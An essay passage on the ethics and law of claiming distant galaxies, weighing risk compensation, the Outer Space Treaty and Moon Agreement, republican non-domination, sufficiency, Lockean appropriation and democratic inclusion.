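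Deudney expects colonies to become independent and to drift apart from Earth culturally and eventually biologically. There would be no common government to settle their disputes, and the colonists could throw rocks at Earth far more easily than Earth could strike back. He would give up colonisation, at least for the foreseeable future, while keeping activities in space that help people on Earth, such as monitoring the climate.

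Supporters often argue that colonies would protect humanity from extinction, but this is a weak argument to people who stay on Earth, because a Mars colony that survived Earth's destruction would not save them. A better objection is that a ban on space settlement would need enforcement. If most countries gave up settlement and one did not, that country could end up controlling the approaches to Earth. Deudney's argument also concerns rival human societies. A single well-governed AI system in charge of all launches might avoid the wars he fears, though he would presumably find that concentration of power alarming.

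Whether people ban settlement or permit it under guardians, Earth's safety depends on what happens within a few light hours of the Sun. A woman who only wanted to be safe in her garden would want people on Earth to be able to inspect anything built near the Sun, veto changes to asteroids' orbits, and vote on what probes may carry and what their owners may do on arrival. Her two galaxies would give her none of these powers. She would do well to trade both galaxies for them before the first launch, while settlers still need launch sites and sunlight that people on Earth can refuse them.

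## Who is entitled to a say in how the cosmos is used

Suppose a few hundred people own the first company that can launch self-replicating probes. Without asking anyone, they claim every galaxy within reach and settle them with uploaded copies of themselves. They also give each person on Earth 100 kW of power and excellent medicine, and they promise to leave the solar system alone and keep that promise. If the woman with the garden has everything she wants, has the group still wronged her by claiming the galaxies without asking her?

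The stranger who sat in an empty house wronged its owner without leaving her worse off, but only because the house was hers. Nobody owns Andromeda, so to have a similar complaint, the woman would have to show either that the galaxies were already partly hers or that the group owed her a say for some other reason.

Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. They lived in one of the richest and safest countries in the world, and on many questions their votes might have changed nothing. Most people now think their exclusion wronged them anyway, so a comfortable life doesn't by itself rule out a right to a say in how the cosmos is used. But Swiss women had to obey the laws that men passed, whereas people on Earth would not have to obey the laws of a distant galaxy.

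### Payment for risk

Under what Bostrom and colleagues call the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people whom others expose to danger, especially when they could not be compensated after the harm. For example, a girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still shares the risk of superintelligence. If it kills her, no one can compensate her, so any compensation has to come in the outcomes where things go well. Everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence would have a claim to compensation, as would anyone else it could harm.

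Bostrom and colleagues ask for a "commensurate" share of the benefits without saying how large that is. One way to work it out is to count death as zero and find the payment that leaves a person's prospects as good as before:

(1 − p) × V_after = V_before

Here p is the risk of death, and V is how much her remaining life is worth to her. Her life afterwards must be worth about 11 per cent more than it was if the risk is 10 per cent, and twice as much if the risk is 50 per cent.

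If a person's wants can be fully satisfied, there is a limit to the risk of death she should accept in exchange for a better life. If the best possible life on Earth would be worth only 1.25 times her present one, nothing could make up for a risk above 20 per cent, not even extra galaxies. A longer life might raise the limit a great deal. If she valued all years equally and could exchange 80 of them for 1,000, she should accept a risk of up to 92 per cent.

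On this argument, the group has done nothing wrong if its gift is large enough for the risk it imposed. But few people would let a stranger play Russian roulette with them, however much he paid the survivors. Compensating people for a risk doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. Money or medicine would satisfy the girl's claim, so it isn't a claim to galaxies in particular. The group would owe her nothing on this ground if it had put nobody in danger.

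Bostrom and colleagues add that the principle could discourage useful experiments. People who take risks often benefit others who never pay them for it. Charging them for the harm they might cause without rewarding them for these benefits could give them worse incentives than doing neither.

### Whether the galaxies already belong to everyone

Nobody made the stars, so nobody seems to have a better claim to them than anyone else. Some philosophers, such as Hillel Steiner, conclude that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. International law contains a similar idea. Under Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, countries must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and doing so is "the province of all mankind". Article II prohibits countries from appropriating outer space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use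 or occupation ...". Nothing in the wording limits either article to the solar system.

Things can be shared in different ways. Any fishing boat may use the high seas, but sisters who inherit a house together cannot sell it without each other's agreement. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty suggests that space is more like the high seas, because it declares space "free for exploration and use by all States". If so, a group could set out without asking anyone, but it could not keep others away.

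The United Nations General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) comes closer to treating the Moon as a shared inheritance. Article 11 begins, "The moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own resources "in place", and the parties must set up an international system for exploiting them when this is about to become feasible. One purpose of the system would be an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and those that contributed to exploration.

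Few countries have accepted these terms. The official list for the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* has 17 parties, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. Neither the United States nor Russia signed, mainly because of the common heritage clause, according to the International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. The agreement covers only the solar system, so it would not help anyone claim a share of the Andromeda galaxy even if every country joined.

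Lawyers also disagree about what private companies may take. Some point out that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids only "national" appropriation. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), which argues for keeping space as a commons, attributes this reading to Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank. The usual reply is that private property depends on a state to recognise and protect it. Article VI also makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and supervise.

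Mining raises a similar dispute, because a mine keeps other people out, which conflicts with the free access that Article I guarantees. But Alexia Armstrong's *Equity in the Space Frontier* (2024) finds that most contemporary scholars think the treaty allows mining. On their view, Article II forbids claims to territory but not the sale of what a miner extracts. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws along these lines. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. They had 61 signatories by January 2026, according to the National Space Facilities Control and Test Center's *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* reads even the Moon Agreement as letting people own resources once they have removed them.

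Negotiations continue. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that countries at a UN meeting that year broadly agreed on non-appropriation and benefit-sharing, but not on what counts as a space resource. The records of the 2026 session, the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), describe a plan to agree on a set of principles by 2027. According to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026), the first of up to six extra meetings took place on 24 September. But one delegate, apparently an American, told the 2026 session that no further binding agreements were needed.

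A right to mine would not obviously give the group a right to whole galaxies. A company that removes a ton of ice from the Moon leaves the rest for others, but replicators that turn every planet into machinery leave nothing for anyone else to use. Claiming galaxies that no probe has reached looks even more like the appropriation that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Still, any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and the probes would travel for millions of years, so the treaty might no longer apply when they arrive.

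If the galaxies belong to everyone jointly, the group has wronged its co-owners despite its generosity, just as a man wrongs his sister if he secretly sells the house they own together and sends her more than half the money.

### Depending on a kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is still not free, because he does as he likes only with his master's permission and has to stay on good terms with him. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in your life at will, without having to answer to you.

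The woman with the garden is in the same position as the slave. The settlers treat her well, but nobody on Earth could make them keep their promise. Even if they were so honest that they would never break it, Pettit would object that her comfort depended on their honesty. A bigger gift would not help, and might make her more dependent.

This gives her a claim over only some settlers. Once people have settled in the nine-tenths of affectable galaxies from which nothing can return, they cannot dominate anyone on Earth. Her claim is strongest over whoever controls the Sun and the launch sites, and would be just as strong if they never sent a probe.

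Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can meet Pettit's standard of freedom, since enough people acting together could always overpower any individual, whatever the law. But the danger of domination seems to come in degrees. A few hundred people who already command all the machines could conspire against one person far more easily than eight billion people could.

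### Enough for everyone

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) gives the best-known argument that the woman has nothing to complain about. Suppose ten people each need five doses of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty doses. If everyone gets four, all ten die, but if eight people get five each, those eight live. Frankfurt concludes that it matters morally whether each person has enough, but not, in itself, whether others have more. By "enough" he means more than survival. A person has enough money if she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be.

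By that standard, the settlers' galaxies are not her concern. But Frankfurt's argument is about economic goods, and political rights work differently. No democracy takes away a billionaire's vote because he already has enough. In *Equality and Respect* (1997), Frankfurt treats a lack of respect as a wrong distinct from inequality. It may be disrespectful to decide the future of the universe without considering what eight billion people think.

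Paula Casal argues in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) that one can agree that helping people who have too little is most urgent and still care how others divide what is left over. If two comfortable neighbours find a chest of gold on land that belongs to neither, it seems unfair for one to keep all of it just because the other can pay her bills.

### Locke's river

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can make unowned land their own by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He compared this to a man taking a long drink from a river, which harms nobody because the whole river is left. A settler who took one galaxy out of 20 billion would be like that man, but the group in the example has taken everything except the solar system. What remains is enough for someone who wants a garden, but it is not as good for someone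 who wants a galaxy.

Locke also thought nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled, but many of the group's stars will burn for billions of years before any probe arrives to use them. He thought property begins with labour, too. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The group has a weaker claim to most of its galaxies than the astronaut has to the plot, because it has done no work in them.

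Nozick defends a weaker version of Locke's condition, partly because the strict version may forbid all property. The last person to take land leaves none for anyone else, so the strict version forbids it. The person before him then took the last piece anyone was allowed to take, so that was wrong too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, including the first. Nozick therefore asks only whether taking something leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned.

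The group passes this test easily, since everyone on Earth is better off than before. But the test strongly favours whoever gets there first, because the group would still pass if it had given each person only a cup of coffee.

### Whom the decision affects

Many supporters of democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. This principle could let future settlers decide almost everything about distant galaxies, because they may far outnumber people on Earth. If the reachable stars support 10³⁵ lives, ten billion people on Earth are one part in 10²⁵ of that number. People on Earth who insisted on governing those galaxies would be like people in Lisbon insisting on governing Brazil because the settlers' ships had sailed from Portugal.

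The settlers cannot vote on the launch because they do not exist yet. The group might offer to speak for them, but the settlers will be copies of its members, so the group would be choosing its own voters.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin points to a deeper problem. Who is affected by a decision depends on which options people consider, and that depends on who is deciding. He argues that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Before the launch, the options might include using up the Sun's light, giving everyone two galaxies or sending no probes at all. All of these affect the woman with the garden, and so does the gift the group chose for her without asking.

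Her claim weakens after the launch, because how a colony in another galaxy runs its schools, for example, makes no difference to her life. She might still care about it, but caring isn't enough to entitle her to a say, just as a man who disapproves of his neighbours' marriage isn't entitled to a vote on it.

### How much power people want

Bostrom and colleagues describe a choice between certain power over one's own life and a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives. The example is meant to show that it takes little power to satisfy people. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who prefers the certain one values power over each additional life less than power over the one before.

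But this doesn't show that her appetite for power has a limit. If her utility rose with the square root of the number of lives she controlled, she would also choose certainty, but she would always want substantially more power. A harder gamble would be a better test. With square-root utility, she would give up control of her own life for a 1 in 30,000 chance of ruling a billion people. Probably very few people would do that, so the conclusion may be right even though the example doesn't establish it.

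The gamble also treats running your own life and running other people's as different amounts of the same thing. Someone who would hate to govern a village may still resent being barred from voting there. One vote among eight billion would give her almost no power over anybody, so if she wants it, it is probably for another reason, such as being treated as an equal.

Bostrom and colleagues use the gamble to argue for spreading power widely, so that everyone keeps a decent degree of control over their own life, perhaps through inalienable rights. By that standard, the group may keep its galaxies but not the power to run the woman's life.

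### What would put it right

The views disagree about the remedy as well as the wrong.

| View | What the group did wrong | Vote | Veto | Share of galaxies | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for risk | Nothing, if the gift matches the risk | Not needed | Not needed | Enough | Enough |
| Joint ownership | Took common property without permission | Only if the owners accept majority rule | Yes | Partly | Partly |
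| Non-domination | Left Earth dependent on its goodwill | Yes, if the result binds the settlers | Yes, over anything that can affect Earth | No | No |
| Sufficiency | Perhaps showed a lack of respect | Yes, as a sign of respect | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Locke's strict condition | Took everything | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nozick's weaker condition | Nothing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Already paid |
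| All-affected principle | Set the terms for Earth alone | Yes, on those terms | No, too strong | No | No |
| Satiable wish for power | Nothing, if people control their own lives | Not needed | Yes, over their own lives | No | No |

Giving every individual a veto over how the cosmos is used would amount to a ban. If 8.2 billion people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be only about 1 in 3,600. Locke made a similar point about resources on Earth: if people had needed everyone's consent before eating, they would have starved despite the plenty around them. A universal veto would also let one stubborn person dominate everyone else. A veto that covered only the solar system would avoid most of these problems, since people who wanted to use other galaxies could do so without touching anything near Earth.

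A vote on how to use the cosmos would need rules about who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could copy themselves to win elections. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let power go to whoever could afford the most copies. One solution is for each new copy or child to receive part of its parent's vote. Shares of galaxies could be divided the same way.

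Countries already have a model for voting on common resources. O'Brien suggests that a body for the Moon could copy the one that governs deep-seabed mining, which has an assembly of all member states and a council of 36. Important decisions there require a two-thirds majority if members can't reach consensus. The girl in Azerbaijan would have a say only through her government, which might not ask her either. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about distant resources than about nearby asteroids, because they care little about gains so far in the future and so are more willing to share them.

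Even if the group's AI correctly predicted that 90 per cent of people would agree, the group would not have their consent, just as someone who borrows a friend's car because he is sure she would say yes does not have her permission. The group might still say that the prediction made a vote unnecessary, a possibility Bostrom and colleagues take seriously. People value political participation partly because it brings in information and partly because it makes decisions reflect what voters want, and a superintelligent AI might do both without an election. Bostrom and colleagues think people may still value taking part for its own sake, or may come to find that quaint.

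Asking for consent would not be enough either if the group had an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if each person had their own capable AI adviser. People would need these advisers before the vote and would have to be able to trust that the group had not built them.

Arranging all this would take time, but the group would lose almost nothing by waiting unless a rival was about to launch first. On Ord's figures, spending ten years on advisers, debate and a worldwide vote would put about one part in 500 million of the galaxies out of reach.
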